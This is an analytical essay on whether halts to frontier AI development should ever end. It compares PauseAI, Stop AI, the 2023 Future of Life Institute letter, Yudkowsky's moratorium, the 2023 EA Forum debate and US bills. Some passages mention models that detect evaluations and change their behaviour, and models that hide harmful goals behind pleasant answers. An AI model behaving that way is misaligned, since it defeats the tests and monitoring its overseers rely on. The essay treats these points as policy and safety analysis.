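# Pausing AI Development or Stopping It for Good: Whether Work Should Ever Resume

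## What would be halted, and what would count as resuming

People who want to halt development of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems disagree about whether it should ever resume. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) asks governments to stop the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, until developers know how to build them safely and under democratic control. Stop AI, a civil-resistance group, wants a permanent ban on AI smarter than humans, arguing that no experiment could show that such a system will stay safe forever.

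For some years this debate was largely about a hypothetical. In 2026 developers began to hold back some of their own work, and a company that stops has to decide what would let it start again. In November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic, a leading developer, had put off training its next model until at least January. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also introduced companion bills containing both a temporary pause and a permanent ban. The bills are still in committee, but the Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress, as Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

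### How developers train a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very long list of numbers (parameters, or weights) that determine how the system turns an input into an output. In pretraining, developers start with random numbers, run huge quantities of text and other data through the network, have it predict the next piece, and adjust the numbers slightly after each error. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, and is the slowest and most expensive stage (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*). In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and solved problems, until it can follow instructions or complete long tasks. Then they deploy it to customers or inside the company. Each answer it gives takes more computation, called inference.

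Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Lawmakers have already used it to decide which models a rule covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP for the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ for President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 317 years to reach 10²⁵. Ten thousand such chips working together at full efficiency would need just under twelve days.

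Because of quantities like these, proposals for a halt usually restrict compute. Only a few companies can carry out a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), so a rule tied to compute would affect almost nobody else. A regulator can also measure compute before the model exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute as an indirect but objective proxy for risk because it allows intervention before uncontrollable capabilities appear.

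A fixed compute limit goes out of date, though. Frontier training compute has doubled roughly every six months, according to figures in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate, a limit set at the level of the largest models would be a tenth of what the largest models use about twenty months later. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. That estimate comes from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A halt at 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore now cover many more models than the few largest. Better algorithms create the opposite problem. Developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability, so a fixed limit will eventually allow systems its drafters meant to stop.

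Compute thresholds also leave a gap after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four routes that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified for reaching frontier capabilities below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of compute at inference. None of the regimes it surveys attaches any duty to inference, and it concludes that thresholds are useful only as a first screen. Heise notes in *AI Safety Report 2026* that improvements already come increasingly from post-training.

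A halt on large pretraining runs would probably slow the growth of capabilities without ending it, which makes it harder to say what would count as resuming. UA.News reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining while smaller-scale research continued. That could count as a halt for someone who wanted to stop larger models, but not for someone who wanted capabilities to stop growing.

### Alignment and superintelligence

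Much of the disagreement about ending a halt is about alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Some writers define alignment more demandingly. In *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, it means that a superhuman system acts according to humanity's values, and the essay objects that nobody has settled which values those are. The choice of definition affects the restart condition, which is what must be shown, and to whom, before halted work may resume. Engineers might one day demonstrate that a system does what its operators intend, but it is hard to see what they could demonstrate about the values of humanity as a whole.

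Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks, but advocates of a halt set quite different thresholds for it. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* quotes a 2025 public statement against building AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Sanders and Casar set a much lower threshold in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Their definition covers any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Some models now on sale may already meet that definition.

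Dean Ball, a critic of the 2025 statement, objected that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". He seems to have a point, at least about the drafting. Unlike compute, capability can be measured only once a system exists, so an official trying to prevent superintelligence needs an earlier sign to act on, and the obvious one is the size of the training run. Stop AI fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. A permitted system could then lead to a forbidden one before any regulator had looked at it. People with this fear tend to want the halt to begin well below superintelligence.

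### Halting one thing and banning another

A halt may apply to training larger models, building superintelligence, or deploying existing systems. Stopping larger training runs would leave today's models in use. A ban on superintelligence would still let companies train larger models that fall short of it. Restricting deployment would affect products that people already rely on, and advocates disagree about how far the restrictions should go. PauseAI wants an international agency to approve deployments separately from training runs, while Stop AI wants governments to destroy existing general-purpose models.

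One person can want to pause one of these and permanently end another. Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence for good, but would pause advanced AI development (with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, according to Landes) only until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules and a review process. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. The ban and the pause are consistent, because a legislator may think that good rules could make the next generation of models tolerable but that no rules could do the same for superintelligence. The government could meet the conditions for ending the pause without anyone having learnt anything new about alignment, though the regulator's rules might require much more.

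Halts also differ in how long their supporters expect them to last. Advocates of a temporary pause expect it to end on a set date or when stated conditions are met. A permanent ban has no restart condition, and only a new law or treaty could undo it. An effective stop is a halt that its advocates do not expect to end under any condition now foreseeable, even if its text allows for an end. Supporters of the same measure can differ on how long it should last. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill in a personal capacity, told the Associated Press in a statement that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", a weaker term than the bill's "permanently".

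Pacing means slowing capability gains without halting them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for it. Diario TI, in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, reports that he considers a stop neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first. He also bases his position on the view, set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the danger depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. If care can reduce the risk enough, a slower pace allows time for that care, while a permanent stop gives up AI's benefits for little in return. Stop AI denies that care can reduce the risk enough.

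### Verifying compliance and verifying safety

Verifying compliance means checking that nobody is doing the halted work, while verifying safety means checking that a proposed system would be safe to build or use. Inspectors could fully verify compliance without learning whether any proposed system would be safe.

The case that inspectors could check compliance rests mostly on hardware. An article in the magazine Persuasion compares the industrial process behind advanced AI to the one behind nuclear weapons, which is large and mostly traceable. But the existing rules examined in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* all depend on compute figures that developers report themselves, and none of the jurisdictions has an independent technical means of checking them. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, argues for a treaty to halt development but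 acknowledges that inspectors may struggle to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. These difficulties are serious, but they concern access, equipment and law, and Scher can point to arms control agreements as precedents.

Safety is harder because the examiner has to predict how a system will behave in circumstances nobody has tried. Some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the report's announcement as carried by AAP. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Developers have responded by combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. An earlier update of the same review, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), calls this defence in depth. The approach is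 sensible for a product whose failures are survivable, but it seems a weak reason to restart work on systems more capable than their overseers, since developers stack safeguards partly because they cannot fully trust any one of them.

Governments might therefore sign a treaty, inspect every large data centre, find full compliance, and still not know after ten years whether a larger model would be safe. They would have gained time, which is what Scher wants from a treaty, but researchers would still have to use it to make progress on safety. Conversely, a laboratory might learn to build safe systems while nobody checks on its competitors. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* observes that one friendly AI does not necessarily stop other unfriendly ones.

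### Four questions for every proposal

The words "pause", "moratorium" and "ban" are an unreliable guide to what a proposal would halt and when work could resume. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* presents the 2025 statement as a call for a prohibition, but it also includes a comment from the computer scientist Stuart Russell describing the statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". It is more informative to ask of each proposal what must stop, who may lift the halt, on what evidence, and what happens if nobody decides.

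Who can lift the halt matters because their interests may affect the decision. Anthropic sets the terms of its own delay, and waiting hurts its competitive position. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A regulator might favor a longer halt, since the public would blame it for a disaster but might never hear of the medicine that a halt delayed. Under PauseAI's plan, an international agency would approve new training runs, while a statutory ban leaves the decision with the legislature.

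The evidence need not be purely scientific. PauseAI asks for democratic control as well as safety. In *Pause World*, a defence of the group's demand, Elmore looks forward to a world in which people ask how much AI they should build instead of how much they can. On that view, the public would still be free to refuse AI that had been proved safe.

The default rule determines whether a halt lapses or continues if nobody makes a decision. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a separate bill in the U.S. Senate to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress enacts legislation that safeguards the public from the dangers of AI. Under that wording, a deadlocked Congress would leave the halt in place. Under a fixed-term pause, developers may resume on the day it expires, whatever anyone has learnt in the meantime. Advocates who would rather settle the terms of resumption later still need to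 choose a default, because the halt will either lapse or continue while they deliberate.

Suppose a town closes its lake to swimmers "until it is proven safe", and the closure lasts until the council lifts it. If "safe" means that bacteria are below a certain level, a laboratory can test the water and the lake could reopen within days. But no test can show that nobody will ever fall ill or drown there, so if that is what the council means, the lake is closed for good, even though the notice has the same wording and no councillor voted for a permanent closure.

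A halt to AI development "until proven safe" could be temporary or permanent, depending on whether such proof is possible. PauseAI (2025) asks for a "temporary pause", but the 2024 version of its proposal accepted that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case governments should never allow the training of such systems. Stop AI already believes the proof is impossible, so it asks for a permanent ban now. The two groups could agree on the wording of a restart condition even though PauseAI thinks it might be met and Stop AI thinks it never will be. They may also differ on how much proof to demand. Engineers open bridges without proof that they will stand forever, but a bridge collapse does not endanger everyone, as an AI failure might.

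## The 2023 letter asking for six months, and the reply that it asked too little

The first request for a pause to attract worldwide attention set a length of time but no standard of proof. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter the Future of Life Institute published days after OpenAI released GPT-4, asked all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so signatories (Fortune, 2023), and the count has since passed 31,000. Yoshua Bengio also signed, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), a notice from Mila, the research institute he founded.

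### What the letter would have halted

The request was narrow, since companies could have kept selling their existing systems and doing most kinds of research. Only the few developers able to train a system more powerful than GPT-4 would have had to hold off doing so. The letter gave no way to tell, before training, whether a system would be that powerful. A few days later the institute suggested, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that a limit on training compute could be used for this purpose.

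During the six months, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside audits, so that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers were also to help policymakers set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power and establish liability for harm. If the companies could not arrange a pause quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

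But the letter never made the restart depend on any of this work. A laboratory that stopped at once and resumed in late September would have complied even if nobody had written a page of protocol. The Future of Life Institute did say that powerful systems should wait until people were confident that the risks would be manageable, which sounds like a restart condition, but it didn't say who would judge. The standard of proof is also inconsistent. "Beyond a reasonable doubt" is the standard in criminal courts, but the supporting footnote cites a much weaker international principle, that AI systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". The letter also gave no length for the government moratorium and no rule for lifting it. A voluntary pause would presumably have lapsed by default, while a moratorium might have lasted until somebody repealed it.

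The institute conceded in its FAQs that the governance work would take longer than six months. It hoped that companies racing one another would use the break to coordinate. It also reassured readers that other countries could not catch up in six months, though a pause that short was unlikely to achieve much.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who had worked on AI risk for two decades, declined to sign the letter. In Time magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large computing clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and cap the compute anyone could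 use for training. They would lower the cap over the years as algorithms became more efficient, which addresses one weakness of a fixed threshold.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI much smarter than people, built with anything like present methods, would most likely not care about them, because nobody knows how to make it care.
2. Humanity would lose a conflict with such a system, and everyone would die.
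3. *The first-try premise:* a failure at that level leaves nobody alive to learn from it, so developers must succeed on the first try that is really critical.
4. Succeeding on such a try takes preparation and scientific insight that the field lacks and could need thirty years or more to acquire.
5. Developers cannot calculate in advance where the dangerous level lies, and might cross it without noticing.
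6. Large training runs must therefore stop everywhere until the preparation is done.

Yudkowsky based the thirty years on how long AI had taken to get from the first proposals to the systems of 2023, which was more than sixty years. He thought that making superhuman systems safe could reasonably take at least half as long. The estimate is loose, but his conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. Six months is a sixtieth of thirty years, and if the work took only ten years, six months would still be only a twentieth of the time needed.

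The argument depends mostly on the premise that developers must succeed on the first try. Without it, they could build something, watch it fail and fix it, as engineers usually do. Weaker AI systems give researchers plenty of practice at this. The premise holds only if that practice fails to carry over to a system able to overpower its makers, and it is hard to see how anyone could test that beforehand.

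Yudkowsky wrote that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves. But he saw no prospect of them being much better prepared in the foreseeable future, and he described no test for ending the moratorium, so his proposal was in effect a stop, though not a permanent ban. MIRI later turned the demand into a draft treaty.

The enforcement terms drew the most criticism. Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country that had signed nothing. Two days later he clarified that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons, only accepting some risk that another country would. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (2023), a discussion of the article on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, one commenter noted that Israel had bombed nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war.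 Another replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. A third thought the plan made sense for anyone who put the chance of doom above 99%, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20%. That seems right about bombing a nuclear power's data centres, though one could support the rest of the moratorium at a much lower chance of doom.

### Five kinds of pause

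In September 2023, when the six months requested in the letter would have been nearly over, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on the EA Forum about pausing AI. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander (2023) sorted their views into five groups: a simple pause, a surgical pause, a regulatory pause, a total stop and no pause.

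The letter asked for a simple pause of six months, or perhaps somewhat longer, and the organisers could find nobody to argue for it. Most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so a laboratory could have observed the pause without changing its plans. Alexander thought the letter was a compromise between different positions, and that people had signed it to support one or another of them. Leahy and Gabe (2023), in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, similarly complained that too many of the people they had talked to wanted progress towards human-level AI to stop, but publicly asked for whatever seemed feasible. The letter's 31,000 signatures are therefore poor evidence of how many people thought the work should ever resume.

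Supporters of a surgical pause would wait until just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most capable models to study. An anonymous laboratory employee defended a version of this in *Aim for conditional pauses* (AnonResearcherMajorAILab, 2023), preferring a pause triggered by evaluations of what a model can do to a blanket ban on anything beyond GPT-4. A surgical pause would last about as long as the leader's advantage over its rivals. In Alexander's example, if China were two years behind, the West could stop for slightly less than two years. But he pointed out that nobody may know when danger is close or how long the lead is. Another problem is that the lead can run out before anyone has solved alignment.

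David Manheim and Thomas Larsen favoured a regulatory pause. Manheim (2023), in *What's in a Pause?*, called a voluntary six-month pause more of a distraction than a serious proposal. He wanted countries to pass laws at once that would, from 2025, ban any system larger than GPT-4 that an international body had not reviewed. The ban on each dangerous type of model would be indefinite, and regulators would relax it as safety experts came to agree that the type was safe. Unlike the letter's pause, this one would continue until someone decided to end it. Alexander expected such regulators to err towards refusal. He noted that America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission had overseen decades without a major accident, largely because hardly anyone built a reactor. A regulator that cautious could make a pause permanent without anyone having voted for that, and Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an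 indefinite AI pause*, opposed a generic pause partly because it might never end.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, defended a total stop. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), he asked for a global pause of several decades, but would also have welcomed a short one, since even a few months might give governments time to step in. Manheim answered that a company certain of resuming in six months would keep building infrastructure and preparing data, while one that might never get approval would risk wasting its investment.

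Alexander placed the position of Holly Elmore, who was leading protests for a pause, close to Bensinger's. She told him by email that his distinction between a mere pause and a regulatory one relied too much on her opponents' framing. She and PauseAI mostly wanted a long pause, during which alignment research might succeed or good regulation might arrive, and which would at least keep people alive if alignment turned out to be impossible.

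Alexander reported that most of the participants thought any pause would have to be temporary, because chips and algorithms keep improving and eventually somebody could train a dangerous system on a laptop. The pause would then end because governments could no longer enforce it, perhaps with alignment still unsolved.

### Belrose's case against any pause

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made the fullest argument for carrying on in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She agreed with Yudkowsky that the danger lies mainly in having only one chance, but argued that a pause would make this more likely. Chip makers could keep improving their hardware during a halt on training. If performance for a given price kept doubling every two and a half years, it would be 16 times as high after ten years and 256 times as high after twenty. Once the halt ended, developers could use all of that improvement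 at once, and researchers would face a far more capable system without having practised on the ones in between. Lifting the halt gradually would help, but she doubted that governments would manage it with rivals catching up and the public divided.

She also thought a pause would damage alignment research by confining it to models that researchers could already align fairly well. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the field had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, and in her view its theorising was often misleading. Since then, training on human feedback had turned hard-to-control language models into helpful assistants. Researchers can also read and alter every number in a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. She argued that ordinary training would almost surely weaken any secret plan a model had to harm people. She thought a pause in only some countries would push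 research into less careful ones, while a worldwide pause would need an enforcer so powerful that it might become a permanent tyranny.

Her opponents answered most of this, though not always well. On the worry about sudden jumps, Bensinger replied that if smarter-than-human AI were three years away, nobody would solve alignment in time, whether progress was smooth or not. Manheim, who agreed with Belrose about temporary pauses, thought this too confident. He made up numbers to illustrate why, with a 50% chance of controlling AI after three years of steady progress, but only 10% after a two-year pause followed by eighteen hurried months. Anyone who thinks alignment has a fair chance of success has reason to take the risk of a sudden jump seriously. The objection seems strongest against a pause with a fixed end. Regulators who approved one model at a time could let capabilities rise in steps,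 and Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, described a pause of that kind. The pause would lift when developers could clearly go some way further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and return before they went beyond that. He thought the whole process could plausibly take decades.

Alexander said that the few alignment researchers he had asked still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. He admitted that this was not a survey.

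The sharpest disagreement was about what a model's good behaviour shows about its goals. Critics including Steven Byrnes argued that a model with quite different goals might also say pleasant things to people with power over it. Belrose answered that internalising a goal roughly means continuing to pursue it in new situations, so the question is how training generalises, and researchers already know a fair bit about that. One commenter doubted that existing tools could distinguish a model that would behave well anywhere from one that had learnt to behave well only in a particular setting. This doubt is more serious now that some models can tell when they are being tested.

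Belrose had also placed the burden of proof on those who want a moratorium, since governments don't pause most new technologies. A commenter on Belrose's essay replied that most technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe. Others defended a limited pause as a stop-gap on the way to a global one, and Belrose asked whether a limited pause would be worse than none if the global one never came. Manheim thought a treaty was possible and cited the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning. Alexander added that governments could negotiate first and sign only if enough others did, so the possibility that China would refuse was no reason to avoid negotiating.

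Manheim was convinced that the two sides differed much more in their predictions than in their values. Optimists about alignment opposed pausing, and he thought the pessimists would in most cases accept evidence that a specific system was safe. If he is right, better evidence should bring them together. But Belrose's fear of a global enforcer does not depend on alignment being easy, and evidence about AI systems alone would not remove it.

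### From a fixed term to conditions

Developers went on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and no government imposed the moratorium the letter had asked for. People who still wanted a halt began to attach conditions to it. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that developers pause together if one of them discovered a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but that condition does not settle when they could resume. Other proposals set a condition for ending the halt. EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, an index of the debate's posts, lists one from October in which Greg Colbourn called for a global stop until there was a consensus on safety. The Future of Life Institute itself dropped the time limit in its 2025 statement, which asks for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can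 build it safely and strong public support for doing so.

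## PauseAI: a halt until systems can be built safely and under democratic control

PauseAI, which started in 2023, wants a halt that lasts until certain conditions are met, with no set end date. Its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* describes a pause "of indeterminate length" and contrasts it with the six months in the Future of Life Institute's letter. The group is small. Da Rui and Fournes write in a 2026 fundraising post, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, that it has run on less than $600,000 in three years and has a presence in more than fifteen countries. Whether its pause would ever end depends on what the conditions mean, and PauseAI has worded them in several ways.

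### The proposal and its versions

In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI wanted every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty creating an agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to approve training runs. Developers would need approval to train models above a fairly small size, and PauseAI suggested a billion parameters as the threshold. They could train much larger or more capable general systems only if someone could guarantee their safety. This stricter rule applied to systems that had more than 10¹² parameters, used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training, or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities.

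The compute limit is lenient compared with similar proposals. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed several in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found others that start regulating at 10²¹, 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. PauseAI relies on the capability test to catch smaller models, but admits that the test would be tricky to enforce.

In February 2025 PauseAI rewrote the opening line, changing "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" to "the most powerful general AI systems" and calling the pause a "temporary pause". It also replaced GPT-4 in the capability test with a score above 86% on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. GPT-4 had itself scored about 86%, so the threshold stayed roughly where it was. The test fits the new opening line badly, because many models that now score above 86% are far from the most powerful.

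PauseAI had also lost patience with summits, which had produced nothing legally binding. It now wanted a faster treaty process that included both the United States and China and that no single country could veto. The document describes the pause as temporary but keeps the clause about never allowing such training if alignment is unsolvable.

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* also describes a way to halt AI development without a treaty. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used for training, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML, so if any one of these companies stopped, the whole industry would have to stop. But a company that stopped voluntarily would presumably also decide when to start again, which is hard to call democratic control.

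### A veto over safe systems

The April 2026 version of PauseAI's proposal goes further on democratic control than the earlier ones. It would let a sufficiently large coalition of countries veto the deployment of a superhuman system even if the system was safe. The coalition could object to the system's values or to the instructions its operators had given it.

The difficulty of restarting would depend on how many countries were needed to block it. If a tenth of the world's countries were enough, a restart would need near-unanimity, whereas a requirement of half would make it more like an ordinary vote. Either way, the rules would favour the halt, because a group of countries could block its end but no single country could block the treaty that began it. That is defensible for anyone who thinks governments can correct an unnecessary delay but not a mistaken deployment. However, researchers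 could never end the pause by themselves, however good their results, because a government might object to a system's values for as long as its own values differed.

### What a proof of safety would have to state

PauseAI states its technical condition more strictly in some places than in others. The proposal's opening line requires only that people know how to build the systems safely, while its treaty measures require a guarantee of safety. In its article on the risks of pausing, PauseAI asks for a good enough consensus that developers can align AI however powerful it becomes, but later in the same article it says that work should resume when building "provably safe AI" becomes possible. Experts often reach a consensus on evidence well short of proof, as they do about vaccines, so requiring proof could make the pause last forever.

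Mathematicians can prove only precise statements. An engineer might prove that a lift's control software never starts the motor while the door sensor reads "open", whatever buttons people press. To do this, she needs an exact description of the software, a list of everything that can happen to it, and a definition of the bad outcome. If she leaves broken sensors off the list, somebody can still fall down the shaft even though her proof is correct.

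Each of these is much harder to supply for a general AI system. Developers hold every weight, which is an exact description in one sense, but they can't work out from billions of numbers what the system will do in every situation. The list of what can happen would have to cover the people the system might persuade or deceive. The definition of the bad outcome would have to cover harms nobody has thought of, and Scholefield and colleagues consider it impossible to anticipate every scenario where AI could cause harm.

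Researchers working on what they call guaranteed safe AI hope to supply these pieces. They want developers to model the relevant part of the world mathematically and specify which effects on it are acceptable. A verifier would then prove that the system meets the specification within that model, or at least put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. This could be valuable for a system with a limited job, such as balancing an electricity grid. But the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, and no proof can show that the model left nothing out. For a system more capable than people at nearly everything, the gap between the model and the world seems too large to call the result a proof of safety.

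The condition can also be read in a more attainable way. PauseAI would let its agency approve certain training runs, so that researchers could learn from larger systems whose safety they could assure. Assuring the safety of one system in one setting requires much less than finding a method that works at every level of power. Experts might be able to do it for a model slightly larger than existing ones, running in a sealed facility. Under that standard, the pause could lift in steps, but it might never start to lift if PauseAI means what it wrote about AI of any power.

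In that case the halt would continue, and PauseAI suggests that people could try to increase their own intelligence with other technologies. The halt would also have to widen as training became cheaper, so PauseAI proposes considering limits on publishing new algorithms and on improving hardware. In 2023 Barnett cited an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in computer vision had halved about every nine months, a rate that would reduce it about ten-thousandfold in ten years. He concluded that governments could plausibly sustain a pause for more than a few decades only by building a global police state, though he was unsure of this. PauseAI's plan is much less drastic, but it also relies on stopping people from sharing ideas, which is much harder than tracking chips.

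### What people would do during the halt

Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, which is separate from PauseAI and has its own leadership and approach. In "Pause World", she writes that independent scientists would use a pause to catch up with the companies. Peer-reviewed research generally covers models that are at least a year old, she writes, and academics can't keep pace with developers who train ever larger systems in private. The near consensus that exists is among people who work for or depend on the AI industry. If the models stopped changing, outsiders could study them and form their own consensus.

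This seems to be the strongest part of her case, because a restart that rests on expert agreement needs experts whose income doesn't depend on the answer. It would help less if the restart required a proof, because researchers might study today's models for ten years and agree on much about them without being able to prove anything about a more capable successor.

Elmore suggests that a body such as the United Nations might oversee the treaty, though she thinks even an agreement between the United States and China would be better than the current situation. Governments would work out how to share the benefits of AI with countries without their own AI programmes, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with civilian nuclear power. People would keep using narrow AI, and might finally run proper trials of its promised cancer treatments. She also lists questions to settle, including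 whether AI can be sentient, how much inequality a society can tolerate, and whether people can live on the proceeds of AI without losing their sense of purpose.

Philosophers and politicians could argue about some of these questions for centuries. Elmore doesn't make the answers a condition of restarting, but someone who wanted the halt to continue easily could. On alignment, she acknowledges that the halt might never end. She asks whether alignment is possible at all, or whether people must keep AI below a certain limit forever, and what principle could justify that limit.

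### The fear of a permafrost

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, worries that people might be unable to end a halt. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, he said it would be tragic if nobody ever developed advanced AI, because he thinks all the paths to really great futures lead through superintelligence. He imagined AI becoming so stigmatised that nobody could say anything positive about it, leading to something like a permanent ban, which he called a "permafrost". He thought this unlikely, though less so than a year earlier. He still wanted slightly more concern about AI than there was at the time, but he worried that nobody could stop the concern at the right level. In the longer transcript quoted in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, he compared the concern to a wrecking ball that people can't control finely.

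Bostrom also thought that a long delay would expose civilisation to other dangers. Suppose, with invented figures, that synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI each carry a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, and that a safe superintelligence would remove the danger from the other two. If AI comes first, civilisation's chance of surviving is 90%. If it comes last, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. But a pause is meant to make AI safer. If hurried AI carried a 50% risk and long preparation cut that to 10%, waiting would raise the chance of survival from 50% to 73%. We therefore can't tell whether AI should come first without knowing how much safer a delay would make it. Bostrom granted that people need some time to prepare, and he returned to the question in a 2026 model of when to build AI.

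Barnett worried more than Bostrom that a pause would never end. He put the chance at 10% to 50%, though his estimate included any legal restriction that had no fixed end and delayed the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments might ban the technology outright, regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it, or extend a pause they had meant to be short. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all its plants.

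He expected governments to extend an AI pause by default. Nobody can strictly prove that a new system is safe when the main fear is that it will hide its intentions even under close examination. He doubted that developers could meet that standard within decades, or perhaps even centuries. The build-up of computing power that Belrose described would make a restart look more dangerous each year. People who feared for their jobs or disliked change would also have reasons to keep the pause going, whatever its original advocates had wanted.

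PauseAI has answered Bostrom directly, saying it would state clearly when development should resume and would halt only the largest general models. That limit should reassure someone who fears losing narrow AI for medicine or driving, but it can't reassure Bostrom, because he fears losing superintelligence. The scope is also wider than the answer suggests, since in the same article PauseAI supports pausing relevant improvements in hardware, algorithms and the way models run.

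Stating the conditions would help if developers could meet them and governments would honour them. Barnett argues that nobody could meet a demand for strict proof. If he is right, stating that demand clearly would make a permanent halt more likely. PauseAI can't count on governments either. It warns its supporters to expect a political compromise and says that its lobbying will have "vaguely directional effects, rather than precise effects". Legislators might well adopt the halt and leave out the conditions for ending it. A duty to review the evidence at fixed intervals and publish what is still missing would offer some protection. The agency in PauseAI's 2025 proposal would hold periodic meetings on the progress of safety research, but would not have to decide anything at them.

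PauseAI has a good answer to anyone who thinks it wants a permanent halt to AI development, but it has given little reason to think its policy wouldn't lead to one.

### Whether "pause" is a polite word for "stop"

Other critics suspect that many advocates want a permanent halt and say "pause" because it alarms fewer people. Some people who openly favour a stop suspect this too, and would like their allies to say so.

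PauseAI added "temporary" to its headline demand but kept the word "never" further down. Da Rui and Fournes write that humanity should not build superintelligence "until or unless" people know how to keep it safe and under control. They call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal", and say that a movement needs one clear demand because it can't rally behind a carefully hedged set of policies. The end state they describe is a global moratorium enforced by a standing body, and it doesn't include a restart.

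On the other hand, PauseAI published all of this itself, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide any of it. It lists never reaping the benefits of AI among the risks of its own policy. Da Rui and Fournes add that they would support a better way of preventing catastrophe if one emerged, which people who simply wanted AI gone would have no reason to do. Even those who ask for a stop don't necessarily want it to last forever. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* quotes Rob Bensinger, who defended a total stop in the 2023 debate, as saying that MIRI's leaders think never building human-level AI would be the worst catastrophe in history. He agreed with Bostrom that society might overreact, but thought it was far more likely to do too little.

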